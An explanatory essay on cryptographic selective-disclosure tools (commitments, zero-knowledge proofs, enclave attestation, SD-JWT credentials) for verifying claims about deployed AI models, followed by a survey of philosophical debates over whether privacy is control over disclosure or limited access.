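# Selective Disclosure as Privacy, and Verifiable Claims about AI Systems

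## What selective disclosure is and how it works

Selective disclosure means revealing chosen facts to chosen people while keeping the rest back. Most of it needs no technology. A patient tells a doctor about a rash but doesn't tell an employer, and a voter in a secret ballot adds to a public total without showing anyone the ballot paper. Philosophers have long argued over whether privacy consists in this ability to choose what others learn or in what others do not in fact know. Computer scientists use the phrase more narrowly, for methods by which one party (the discloser) proves a particular fact to another (the verifier) without handing over the records behind it. These methods have become important for artificial intelligence because developers make many claims about their models that outsiders cannot check, and full disclosure would reveal trade secrets and sometimes other people's data.

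Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' notes. An outside auditor has tested the model on medical questions and reported a good result. The developer runs the model on its own computers, so the hospital sees only the text it sends and the text it gets back. The hospital wants to know whether the model answering it is the one the auditor tested. The developer wants to show that it is, without revealing the weights (the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves), the training data, or the records of its other customers.

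The worry that a seller might substitute a different model has some basis. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, when the researchers bought access from Google, but about 37% when they bought what was supposedly the same model from three resellers. They also checked the identity of 24 resold models, and 11 failed. These results show how little buyers can see of what they are getting, though they are not evidence that established developers swap their models, since the resellers were unofficial.

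A provider can serve a different model from the one it advertises without intending fraud. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several substitutions, which may be deliberate or accidental: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a version with some extra training, or a "quantized" copy, whose weights the provider has rounded to fewer digits so that it costs less to run.

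Studying the answers can only partly show the hospital whether it is getting the model it was promised. Honest providers also change how a model writes, by adjusting its randomness (the "temperature") or adding standing instructions, and a naive test would flag these changes as a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for them. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look odd. With 200 requests, it detected a provider diverting a tenth of its traffic at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. But it detected nothing at that rate in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model running on the developer's own platform. The hospital's situation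 is similar, because the most likely change is an unannounced move between versions. The hospital also can't run the test itself, because the test requires running the claimed model locally and the hospital doesn't have the weights.

### What there is to disclose

Developers have most reason to guard the weights, since anyone with a copy can run the model. Outside researchers ask for the weights so they can study the model's internals. Authors and publishers ask whether the training data includes their work. Governments ask how much computing power went into training, as a rough guide to how capable a model may be. Buyers and regulators ask for test results. The hospital mostly cares about the deployed configuration, which covers the model version, its numerical precision and the instructions it runs under. The hospital's patients have an interest in how the developer handles the text it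 receives.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a *Model Documentation Form* that entitles different recipients to different items of information. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities, or "downstream providers", which are companies that build the model into their products. Developers are to give downstream providers their items without being asked. The AI Office and national authorities get theirs only when the AI Office makes a request that states its legal basis and purpose.

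Major AI developers have been disclosing less to the public, at least by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores them out of 100, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers were least open about training data, training compute and what happens after release. Changes to the index probably account for some of the drop. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's page, says the 2025 edition made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time.

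Readers have to take most of what developers publish on trust. *AIBoMGen* (2026) criticizes model cards, the documentation pages that accompany many models, as self-declared statements with no cryptographic check or outside oversight. A more structured alternative is the "AI bill of materials", an inventory of what went into a model. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) gives a sample for a model that predicts cancer risk. It lists a fingerprint of the model file, the name of the cancer registry that supplied the training data, the numerical precision and the type of chip. Someone who has the model file can check the fingerprint, but they have to trust whoever wrote the entry about the registry.

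### The basic tools

A hash function turns a digital file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which serves as the file's fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight in a model's file gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash. An auditor can therefore record the hash of a model's weights to identify exactly which model it tested.

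A digital signature ties a document to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the document since. In practice, the signer signs the document's hash. Unlike an ink signature, a digital signature is valid only for the document it was made for. The verifier still has to know whose key it is. Web browsers handle this with registries that match public keys to domain names, as OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* explains. A signature shows only that the signer vouched for a statement, which may still be false if, for example, the auditor who signed it made a mistake or was paid to lie.

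A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it. In the simplest kind, the discloser picks a long random number *r* and publishes *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where *m* is the data and H is a hash function. To open the commitment later, the discloser reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can check them by recomputing *c*. The commitment is hiding, meaning that an observer has no practical way to learn anything about *m* from *c*. It is also binding, meaning that the discloser can't find a different *r* and *m* that produce the same *c*. A developer who commits to its weights before an audit can't later claim that the audit concerned a different model.

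Opening a commitment reveals the data, so a developer that wants to keep its weights secret permanently needs a different tool. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The friend puts the balls behind their back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, you are right every time. This property is called completeness, which means that a true statement always convinces. If the colours are the same, you can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. This property is called soundness, which means that a false statement almost never convinces. The friend never learns which ball is red. They could have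 written a list of swaps and correct answers without you, so your answers taught them only that the colours differ. Cryptographers use this idea to define the third property, zero knowledge.

For the hospital, the statement would be: "I know weights *W* and a random number *r* such that *c* = H(*r*, *W*), and *W* applied to your prompt *x* produces the answer *y*." The first half matters because without it the developer would have shown only that some set of weights produces that answer, which is true of nearly any answer. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) uses proofs of this kind to support claims about a model's accuracy and fairness without revealing the weights, though the computation required rises steeply with the size of the model.

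Selective disclosure can also rely on hardware. A secure enclave is a part of a processor, or a protected machine, designed so that even its operator can't read or alter what is inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". Attestation lets an outside verifier confirm that the enclave is real and find out which software it runs. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that cannot leave the chip. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the hash with that of software it has reason to trust.

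Schnabl and colleagues combine these pieces in a design that closely fits the hospital's case. The auditor encrypts its test code and audit set (the data it tests the model on) and sends them to an enclave. The developer does the same with its weights, so neither sees what the other sent. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the score, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, the code and the audit set. Later the developer loads its model into an enclave that serves customers, which shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the published one. Every answer reaches the hospital with its own attestation, linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. If the developer wants to serve a quantized copy, an enclave can round the original's weights and attest that the copy came from them.

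The hospital has learned what it wanted to know without seeing any of the model's weights, but it has to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require this trust, but it takes more computation. The choice between the two methods depends largely on whether avoiding the trust is worth the extra computation.

### A credential with eight statements

Often the discloser holds a set of facts that somebody else has already checked, and wants to show only a few of them. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) describes a method for doing this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published it in November 2025. A JSON Web Token is a signed record of named values, of the kind websites use to pass along a user's identity. The selective version, called SD-JWT, involves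 an issuer who signs the facts (here, the auditor), a holder who keeps them (the developer), and a verifier (the hospital).

Say the auditor has established eight things about the model:

1. the hash of the weights file
2. its score on the auditor's medical questions, 84.1%
3. how often it refuses dangerous requests
4. the computing power used in training
5. the sources of the training data
6. the numerical precision at which it runs
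7. how long the developer keeps customers' prompts, 30 days
8. the weaknesses that the auditor found

For each statement, the auditor generates a new random number, called a salt, and puts it in a package with the statement's name and value. The auditor hashes each package, giving *h*₁ to *h*₈, and shuffles the eight hashes so that their order reveals nothing. It then puts the hashes in a document with the auditor's name, an expiry date and the name of the hash function, and signs the document. The developer receives the signed document and all eight packages.

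When the hospital asks, the developer sends the signed document and only the first two packages. The hospital checks the auditor's signature with the auditor's public key, then hashes the two packages and looks for the results among the eight hashes in the document. If both are there, the auditor vouched for those exact statements. If the developer had changed 84.1% to 94.1%, the package's hash would not be in the document, and the hospital would reject it. The hospital can't read the statements behind the other six hashes. The standard's example is similar, with eight hashes for details such as the name, address and birthdate of a fictional John Doe.

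The salts matter because most facts worth hiding have few possible values. A score from 0.0 to 100.0 with one decimal place can take only 1,001 values. If the auditor hashed the statement without a salt, a hospital that knew the usual wording could instantly hash all 1,001 versions and see which one appeared in the document. A salt of 128 random bits, the minimum that Fett and colleagues recommend, multiplies the work for each guess by about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Each statement also needs its own salt. If they all shared one, the first package the developer opened would reveal it to the hospital, which could then start guessing the other statements.

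The developer chooses what to reveal and will presumably not volunteer statement eight. But under the standard, the auditor, as issuer, decides which statements the developer may hide, and can put any of them into the signed document in plain text, where every verifier will see them. The hospital can also count the unopened hashes to learn how many statements were withheld, unless the auditor has mixed in decoys, which are random hashes that correspond to no statement.

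By default, anyone who obtains a credential can present it as their own. A reseller could copy the developer's credential and show it to another hospital. Key binding prevents this. The auditor includes the developer's public key in the signed document, and the hospital requires whoever presents the credential to sign a fresh random challenge with the matching private key. The hospital then knows that it is dealing with the developer and that the auditor examined a model with a certain hash, but not that this model is the one now answering prompts. To confirm that, the hospital still needs an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof, which it can connect to the credential through the hash in statement one.

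A further weakness is that repeated uses of one credential can be linked. The signature and the eight hashes are the same at every showing, so two verifiers who compare what they received will recognise the same credential, even if the holder revealed different facts to each, or none at all. This is a serious problem for a private person. If someone proves only their age at one clinic and only their postcode at another, both clinics can learn both facts by sharing their records. A developer is not anonymous to its customers, but it has a similar problem if it shows its training compute to a regulator and its data sources to a publisher and doesn't want anyone to combine the two.

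The usual remedy is to issue a batch of credentials with the same content but different salts and keys, and to use each one once. This stops verifiers from linking them, as long as the revealed facts don't identify the holder, as the hash of the weights would. It doesn't protect the holder from a verifier who passes the credential back to the issuer, and Fett and colleagues state that no scheme based on salted hashes can prevent this. Other designs, known as anonymous credentials, have stronger properties.

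### Structured transparency

Each of these tools protects against something different, and it is easy to use one and overlook a risk it doesn't cover. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) offer a vocabulary for identifying such gaps. They define a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may learn what, when and for what use. One of their examples is an airport sniffer dog, which signals that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

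They name three problems. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can pass it on. If the developer gave the hospital the weights so that it could hash them itself, the hospital, or anyone who broke into its network, could keep a working model indefinitely. The bundling problem is that people often can't verify a fact without seeing other information along with it. The birthdate on a driver's licence, for example, proves its owner's age only together with the rest of the card. A developer has similar trouble proving to a regulator how much computing power it used, because the training logs needed as proof may also reveal how the training worked. Bringing in a trusted third party, such as an auditor, deals with both problems but creates the recursive oversight problem, which is that somebody must then oversee the auditor. An auditor with access to the weights, the logs and the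 customers' records knows more than anyone else involved.

In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) apply the framework to AI and add an edit problem, which is that whoever stores a piece of information can change it before sending it on without the recipient knowing. They illustrate this by asking whether a deployed model's predictions are "actually coming from the original audited model", which is almost exactly the hospital's question.

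Against these problems Trask and colleagues set five components. They explain them with a letter, and each has a counterpart in the hospital case.

| Component | In a letter | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The auditor tests weights that it never sees, and the developer processes patients' notes that it can't read |
| Output privacy | What the writer leaves out | Nobody can work back from the model's answers to a record in its training data |
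| Input verification | The signature | The hospital can confirm that the audited weights, and no others, went into the computation |
| Output verification | The wax seal | The hospital can confirm that the score came from the agreed test code, run without changes |
| Flow governance | A safe with a combination lock | The developer can't change the arrangement without the auditor's consent |

A system can have input privacy without output privacy. If a perfectly encrypted computation shows that the mean age of 1,000 people is 27, and that the mean without one of them is 26.98, anyone who sees both results can calculate that the missing person is about 47, even though nobody saw an individual's age. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* uses a similar example with averages. The standard defence, differential privacy, adds enough random noise that results are nearly the same whether or not any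 one person is in the data. A model trained on patient records can also leak them through its outputs, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Keeping the weights in an enclave does not prevent this.

Verification used to require giving up some privacy, since a tax inspector had to read the accounts to check them. Trask and colleagues' main claim is that newer tools loosen this trade-off by letting an outside auditor learn the result of a test and know that the test ran properly, while learning nothing else. This is also their answer to the problem of recursive oversight, since an auditor who never sees a model's weights can't leak them. The argument seems right but incomplete, because someone still has to choose the tests and write the code.

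Flow governance is the easiest component to neglect in a technical design. The other guarantees may offer little protection if the developer can switch them off at will. One remedy is to split control. A number such as 5 can be split into two shares, −1 and 6, held by different people, and neither share alone reveals anything about the 5. If the key that unlocks a model is split this way among the developer, the auditor and a regulator, none of them can unlock the model without the other two. Secure multi-party computation extends this method so that the holders can jointly calculate with numbers that none of them can read.

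The framework offers ways to implement information flows, but it doesn't settle which flows ought to exist, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could train an algorithm on people's browsing under full encryption, with differential privacy on the results, and then use what it learned to manipulate those same people. Trask and colleagues ask of any supposedly ideal flow, "ideal for whom". In the hospital's case, the developer, the auditor and the hospital would probably design the arrangement among themselves, and the patients whose notes pass through it would have no say unless one of the three asked them.

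## Is privacy control over disclosure or limited access?

The patients in the hospital example have no say over where their notes go, but an enclave keeps everyone at the developer from reading them. Whether these patients lose any privacy depends on what privacy is. On the control view, privacy is a kind of control over information about oneself, so having no say may already be a loss. On the access view, privacy depends on how much access others actually have to information about oneself, and the developer's staff have read nothing. Most theorists who have taken sides favour control, although several recent papers argue for access. Other theorists prefer contextual integrity, the view that privacy is the flow of information according to the norms of its social context.

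### The case for control

Alan Westin, an American scholar of law and government, wrote the best-known definition of privacy as control in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). He described privacy as the claim of individuals, groups or institutions to decide "when, how, and to what extent" other people learn about them. A year later, the legal philosopher Charles Fried argued that control is part of the idea of privacy. Nobody is watching a man alone on a desert island, but Fried thought we could speak of the man's privacy only ironically, because there is nobody to whom he could grant or deny access. Austin (2019), in *Re-reading Westin*, pairs this with an example from the philosopher Beate Rössler. Someone who has fallen into a crevice is alone and out of reach, but few people would say that she is enjoying her privacy.

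Austin traces the appeal of defining privacy as control to the fact that people can have too much privacy as well as too little, whereas nobody complains of having too much bodily integrity. Nearly everyone wants some people to know some things about them, and the right balance differs from person to person, so it is natural to think that each person should choose their own.

The programmer Eric Hughes gave the view its most quoted slogan in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), which he wrote for a movement that wanted to defend privacy with cryptography. He distinguished a private matter, which one doesn't want the whole world to know, from a secret matter, which one doesn't want anybody to know. A diagnosis that a patient has discussed with her doctor and her husband is still private but no longer secret. Hughes defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world", which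 is very close to the definition of selective disclosure. One of his examples is buying a magazine with cash, where the clerk has no need to know who the customer is.

*An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy* (Mainz, 2021) uses the philosopher David Matheson's formula as the standard version of the control view: A has privacy relative to B and fact *f* if and only if A controls whether B knows *f*. This makes privacy a relation between two people and a fact, so a woman who tells her sister that she is pregnant may still have full privacy about it relative to her employer.

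On the view of Julie Inness, another control theorist, the woman loses no privacy relative to her sister by confiding in her. When we confide in someone, Inness wrote, "we are including another within our realm of privacy, not lessening our privacy". Menges (2020), in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, agrees but admits that the speaker does lose something, because one more person knows the fact and the speaker can no longer make sure that it goes no further. This is a loss of privacy if privacy is like secrecy, which sharing uses up, but not if it is like intimacy, which two people can share without either having less. The comparison with intimacy has some force, because if the sister had learned the same fact by reading the woman's messages, the woman would have a complaint that she doesn't have now.

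### The case for access

Ruth Gavison, a legal scholar, held in 1980 that a person has perfect privacy when she is completely inaccessible to others. For Gavison, a person's accessibility depends on what others know about her, how much attention they give her, and whether they can get physically near her. None of these depends on whether she chose her situation. Fried's islander and the woman in the crevice therefore have a great deal of privacy, probably far more than they want. An access theorist can say that Fried and Rössler mistook privacy that is worth little to the people who have it for a lack of privacy.

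The access view also explains how we can say that someone gave up her privacy. If privacy were simply choice, nobody could give it up by choosing to. Austin finds this idea in Westin too. Westin's definition begins with the famous sentence about deciding for oneself, but goes on to describe privacy as a voluntary and temporary withdrawal from society into one of four states: solitude, intimacy, anonymity or reserve. A person may choose whether to withdraw, but the privacy she chooses is a state in which others learn less about her.

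Access theorists disagree about whether privacy depends on what others could find out or on what they have found out. In the version that Mainz credits to Gavison and Anita Allen, A has privacy when there are extraordinary limits on B's *ability* to know a fact about A. William Parent held instead that people have privacy as long as others possess no undocumented personal knowledge about them, meaning roughly knowledge that isn't already on the public record. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020) point out in *Too Much Info* that the ability view is close to a control view, because if B can find out a fact whenever B likes, A doesn't control whether B knows it. Recent defenders of the access view, such as Kevin Macnish, therefore insist on actual access.

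Two test cases have dominated the argument. In Parent's case, a person freely tells a friend everything about himself, however intimate. He controls what he reveals, so the control view seems to imply that he has kept all his privacy. Parent thought it obvious that the person had given much of it away. If so, control isn't enough for privacy.

Macnish describes the opposite case. Someone leaves a diary on a table in a café, comes back half an hour later and finds it in a stranger's hands. The stranger truthfully explains that she picked it up to keep it safe and didn't open it. For that half hour, the owner couldn't have stopped her from reading it. Yet Macnish thinks the owner has lost no privacy, and most people who picture the owner's relief will probably agree. If so, privacy doesn't require control either. The case descends from one Judith Jarvis Thomson described in 1975, in which a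 neighbour invents an X-ray device that can see through walls but doesn't point it at anyone's house.

Macnish was considering a much larger example. Edward Snowden revealed that the American and British intelligence agencies NSA and GCHQ had collected enormous amounts of phone and internet data, most of which no employee ever looked at. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said this diminished nobody's privacy, while many critics said it diminished everyone's. In *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, Menges (2020) follows Macnish in suggesting that the two sides may have been using different concepts of privacy.

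### Lundgren's dilemma

A control theorist can answer either test case fairly easily. She can reply to Parent that the man who tells his friend everything has less control afterwards, since the friend may repeat it and he can't take back what he said. On this answer, people have privacy to the degree that they have control. She can reply to Macnish that privacy depends on whether others respect the owner's claim to control. The stranger fully respected that claim, so the owner lost no privacy.

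Björn Lundgren, whose argument Menges sets out to rebut, objects that she can't give both answers. If privacy depends on others' respect, then a man who tells everything to perfectly respectful friends keeps all his privacy, and Parent's objection returns. Lundgren's own example is a couple who accidentally leave a webcam streaming. It would be very odd to say that their privacy is intact, even if every viewer sincerely accepts that they should have control over the pictures. If privacy instead depends on the person's own degree of control, then the talkative man and the couple do lose privacy, but so does the diary's owner, who had less control for half an hour, and Macnish's objection returns.

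Lundgren considers defining privacy as control over how one can present oneself to others, which gets both cases right. The talkative man has left himself little room to present himself differently, while the owner of an unread diary has as much room as before. But in these cases, this control is reduced only when somebody learns something, so Lundgren concludes that the definition is an access view in different words.

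Whether the dilemma succeeds depends on how it defines control. If control means that nobody could get at the information, hardly anyone ever has it. A diary's owner would lack control even while holding the diary, because a stronger person could snatch it. Control theorists presumably never meant anything so demanding, though they seldom said what they meant.

### Menges's reply: source control

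Menges uses an example from John Locke to try to say what people who define privacy as control should mean by "control". A man is in a room with someone whose company he enjoys, and he decides to stay. He doesn't know that the only door is locked. He couldn't have left, but staying is still his own doing, since nobody forced him and he stayed because he wanted to. The man lacks what Menges calls "effective choice" (the power to settle whether or not something happens) but has "source control", which means that he is the right kind of source of what happens.

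Applied to privacy, this idea means that a person has privacy about a piece of information if and only if either it flows to nobody else or she is the right kind of source of the flow. Nobody opened the diary, so its owner kept her privacy. The man who told his friend everything kept his, because he was the source of what the friend learned. The couple with the webcam lost theirs, because they didn't mean to send the pictures.

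One of Menges's variants of the diary case closely matches the locked room. The stranger is very strong and has firmly decided to read the last entry before three o'clock, whatever the owner says. At five to three the owner comes back, worried about becoming forgetful, and asks the stranger to read that entry. She couldn't have prevented the reading, but it happened because she asked for it. The table shows how three views classify the main cases.

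| Case | Control as effective choice | Source control | Actual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary left in the café and never opened | Loss | No loss | No loss |
| Stranger reads the diary before the owner returns | Loss, from the moment of leaving it | Loss, when the stranger reads it | Loss, when the stranger reads it |
| Owner returns and asks the stranger to read an entry | Loss, from the moment of leaving it | No loss | Loss |
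| Couple accidentally leave a webcam on and people watch | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Person freely tells a friend everything | Disputed | No loss | Loss |

Menges adds an argument from determinism, the thesis that earlier causes settle everything that happens. If determinism is true, arguably nobody has ever had an effective choice about anything. A view that ties privacy to effective choice would then imply that nobody has any privacy, even about a diary locked in a safe. That implication seems wrong, and source control avoids it.

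The weak point is the phrase "the right kind of source". Menges offers two ways to define it. In the first, borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, the person wants the information to flow and also wants to have that desire. In the second, from medical ethics, she acts intentionally, understands what is at stake and is under no coercion. Menges admits to not knowing the full answer. Menges says that people who put their whole lives online often do lose privacy, because they don't understand how the platform works and so aren't fully in control. That may be true, but until someone says how much understanding is enough, a defender of the view can explain away almost any awkward case.

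Source control also seems to give up the intuition that made control attractive. No information about Fried's islander flows to anyone, so he automatically meets Menges's condition and has complete privacy. Gavison would agree with that conclusion, but Fried thought it absurd.

### Three kinds of control

Mainz answers the same counterexamples differently, by separating three things that "control" might mean:

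- **Positive control:** A wants to give B access to the fact, and can.
- **Republican control:** B couldn't get access even by trying.
- **Negative control:** B doesn't try to get access, or tries and fails, and A doesn't voluntarily let B in.

The names come from political philosophy. Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference, from positive freedom, the ability to do things. Philip Pettit added republican freedom, which requires that nobody has the power to interfere, so a slave lacks it even if his master is kind and never interferes.

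Most of the counterexamples to the control view involve positive or republican control. The philosopher Steve Matthews imagined a man who loses his voice just as he is about to tell his friends about his love life. The man has lost positive control, since he can't tell them, but he has as much privacy as before. The owner of the unopened diary lost republican control, since the stranger could have read it, but kept negative control, since the stranger didn't try. Parent's talkative man lost negative control by giving his friend access, so the negative control view agrees with Parent that he lost privacy. If privacy is negative control, all the classic counterexamples fail.

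Mainz argues that this success doesn't help the control theorist, because the negative control account collapses into the access view. A loses negative control only if B tries to get the information and succeeds, or if A hands it over, and B gains access either way. So any loss of privacy on the negative control account is also a loss on the access view, and an access theorist can say that access was what mattered all along. To resist this argument, the control theorist would need a case where someone loses privacy though nobody learns anything, and any such case would closely resemble the unopened diary.

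The fit is slightly less exact than Mainz claims. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt describe a diary that the wind blows out of its owner's bag. A pedestrian who picks it up for her can't help reading some of the open page. He didn't try to get access and the owner didn't grant it, so under Mainz's definition, taken literally, the owner keeps her negative control even though the pedestrian now knows something that was in her diary. The obvious repair is to drop the word "try", but then having negative control just means that B doesn't have the information, and control collapses completely into limited access. An anonymous reviewer complained that Mainz's definition made this collapse obvious from the start. Mainz replied that this was the point, since removing the clauses responsible would bring back the old counterexamples.

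Mainz accepts that source control doesn't collapse in this way but rejects it because of a case called Moving Day. Outsiders are wiretapping every citizen of a town against their will. The citizens then all choose to move into houses of thin, transparent glass. The wiretappers now watch and listen from outside, as can any passerby, and the citizens know it. If the citizens moved freely, then on Menges's view they had no privacy about their home lives before and have full privacy now, even though more people know more about them. Mainz finds this very strange. I agree, but Menges has already accepted the principle behind it by holding that a person can tell the public intimate facts without losing privacy. *Three Control Views on Privacy* (Menges 2022) still judged source control the most promising version of the control view.

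Both views can also be repaired so that they agree. Under the repaired access view, people lose privacy only when others learn something they intended to keep private. The repaired source control view also covers what others work out from information that a person shared. Suppose that Annabel gives a DNA sample to a study of a common disease. If a researcher finds a gene linked to that disease, she loses no privacy. If he works out that she has a rare disorder that she wanted to keep to herself, she does, even though she gave him the sample willingly. Of the six test cases in the table, two count as losses of privacy under the original source control view and five under the original access view. Under both repaired views, the same three do. The argument is that the repaired views will always classify cases alike, although for different reasons.

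This settlement favours the control side. It makes the access view depend partly on the person's own intentions, so Parent's talkative man no longer loses any privacy. Parent rejected control because it led to that verdict, so an access theorist who shares Parent's intuition has no reason to accept the repair. The two views may also still differ, because under the repaired access view, privacy is lost whenever the reader has reason to *think* that the owner wants privacy. If someone leaves a diary in a café secretly hoping that a stranger will read it, and a stranger guiltily does, the owner loses privacy under the repaired access view but not under source control.

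### What the right to privacy protects

People can lose privacy without anyone violating their right to it. On the access view, a woman who invites strangers to watch her at home loses privacy, but nobody has wronged her. So control might matter to the right even if privacy itself is a matter of access. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt defend a control account of the right, on which someone violates it by taking away a person's control over access to personal information, whether or not anyone then looks.

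They first have to say what kind of control they mean. Smith likes telling his colleague Jones about his sex life. One day, Jones puts his fingers in his ears as Smith begins another story. If the right to privacy protected positive control, Jones would be violating Smith's right by refusing to listen, which is absurd. In a second version, Peter is in the room unnoticed and later tells Jones what Smith said. If anyone has violated Smith's right, it is Peter, by eavesdropping. The right therefore protects a person's ability to keep others out, and doesn't entitle anyone to be listened to. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt call this ability negative control and define it as being capable of stopping someone who tries to get in, which is a stronger definition than the one Mainz gave a year later.

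They also require that another person be responsible for the loss. The pedestrian who reads a page of the windblown diary violates no right, even though he learns what it says. This gives them another explanation of Macnish's case. Perhaps the reason nobody violated the owner's right in the café is that she forgot the diary herself, and it doesn't matter that it stayed shut.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's main test case is a wiretap. Smith taps the phone of his neighbour Jones, who is away for months and never uses it. Smith hears nothing, but Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think he has clearly violated Jones's right to privacy. A control account can explain this and an access account can't. They call this a reason to favour control but don't claim that it settles the matter. Munch (2021) replied in *Why ‘Negative Control’ is a Dead End* that negative control has nothing to do with violations of the right.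 In a rejoinder, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt granted that their critics' counterexamples were genuine but kept the idea of negative control.

The wiretap case is weak evidence, however, because Mainz's judgement about his own central example changed within a year. When he returned to it in 2021, he found it more intuitive to call the wiretap an *attempt* to violate Jones's right. Powell (2025), in *Privacy*, complains more broadly that the literature relies too heavily on thought experiments and intuitions to define the right.

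Lundgren (2021), in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, shows how an access theorist could accept the verdict on the wiretap without accepting the control theory. On this account, the right to privacy includes a right not to have others put one's privacy at risk. Suppose a hacker breaks the security on someone's cloud storage, so that anyone could read her files, and by luck nobody does. A control theorist would say the hacker violated her right by taking away her control. Lundgren can agree that the hacker violated her right, but explain the violation by the risk of access the hacker created. The same explanation applies to a prisoner whose cell door has a hatch that a guard could open at any time but never does.

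This account needs a threshold, because almost anything a person does might slightly raise the chance that someone's secrets get out. Lundgren suggests counting only substantial increases in risk. A dummy hatch is a harder case. It can't open, so it creates no risk, but the prisoner doesn't know this and may change his behavior as much as he would for a real one. Lundgren shows that one could stretch the right to privacy to cover false beliefs and uncertainty about risk, but thinks this would confuse it with a right to know that one's privacy is safe. That seems correct. The prisoner has a serious complaint about the dummy hatch, but his complaint is that someone is deceiving or intimidating him.

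The choice of account affects how one judges mass surveillance. On Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's account, the NSA violated people's rights as soon as it stored their data where they couldn't stop its staff from accessing it. On a simple access account, it violated those rights only when an employee looked at the data. On the risk account, whether it violated them would depend on how likely the collection made it that someone would look, and so on the agency's safeguards as well as its powers.

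### Control as a legal ideal

Lawmakers often describe control as the aim of privacy law. *Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, a book chapter, quotes European Parliament press releases promising that people "should have full control over their data". In practice people have very little control. They click "I agree" under terms that few of them read, and companies then do much as they like. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor interviewed in *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2024), argues that models of privacy built on consent and choice fail for this reason, and that the law should impose substantive duties on companies instead. Some critics go further and say control makes matters worse, because a click can legitimise almost any collection of data.

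Michael Birnhack, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, answers these critics in *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (2026). The split is partly transatlantic. In an early summary of the argument, Birnhack (2023) joked that American privacy scholars roll their eyes at the mention of control while European ones nod. Birnhack concedes that people have little control, especially against companies whose business is data, but denies that this discredits control as an ideal, because the frequent failure of consent shows only that something is wrong with how the law now arranges it.

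Birnhack also thinks the critics' idea of control is too narrow. Consent happens once, at the start, but Birnhack wants control to be continuous. Birnhack argues that the law should keep creating "data meeting points", occasions after the first collection when people can find out what has happened to their data and do something about it. Rights to see, correct or delete a record are natural examples.

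The point about failed consent is sound but answers only part of the criticism. *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control* separates the complaint that notices and consent forms work badly from the complaint that nobody could manage their own data in a modern digital environment, however good the forms. Continuous control helps with the first problem but may worsen the second, since it gives people more to manage. In *The Case for Control Without Consent in Data Privacy Law*, Bougiakiotis would abolish consent and keep control as data rights. One of his reasons is that even perfectly rational people would free-ride on one another's privacy and leave everyone worse off.

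Austin compares choosing among services that all collect the same data to shopping in a neighbourhood where none of the three grocers sells fresh fruit or vegetables. Residents can choose freely among the goods on offer, but better nutritional labels would do little for them. Clearer consent forms don't help people much either when they can choose only among such services. Austin wants the law to ensure that people can actually choose solitude, anonymity and the other states that Westin described. This draws on both views, because people make the choice and the law keeps states of limited access available to them. An access theorist could accept most of Birnhack's programme, because a person can think that privacy consists in others not knowing and still think that giving people control is the best way to secure it.

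### The power to reveal selectively

Hughes's slogan combines the powers to reveal and to withhold, but the test cases suggest that neither is necessary for privacy. The man who lost his voice couldn't reveal anything and had as much privacy as before. The diary's owner couldn't withhold anything for half an hour and, if Macnish is right, lost no privacy. Some control theorists reject the second verdict, arguing that the stranger gained a power she shouldn't have had over the owner. They can keep the slogan as a definition, but for everyone else it works better as a description of what protects privacy and of what people can reasonably claim a right to.

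The credentials described earlier give the holder a strong form of the power to withhold. A verifier can't feasibly read an unopened statement, so the holder has republican control over it, which the diary's owner lacked. That control ends once the holder opens the statement. Parent would say that opening it always reduces the holder's privacy, while Inness and Menges would say that it needn't.

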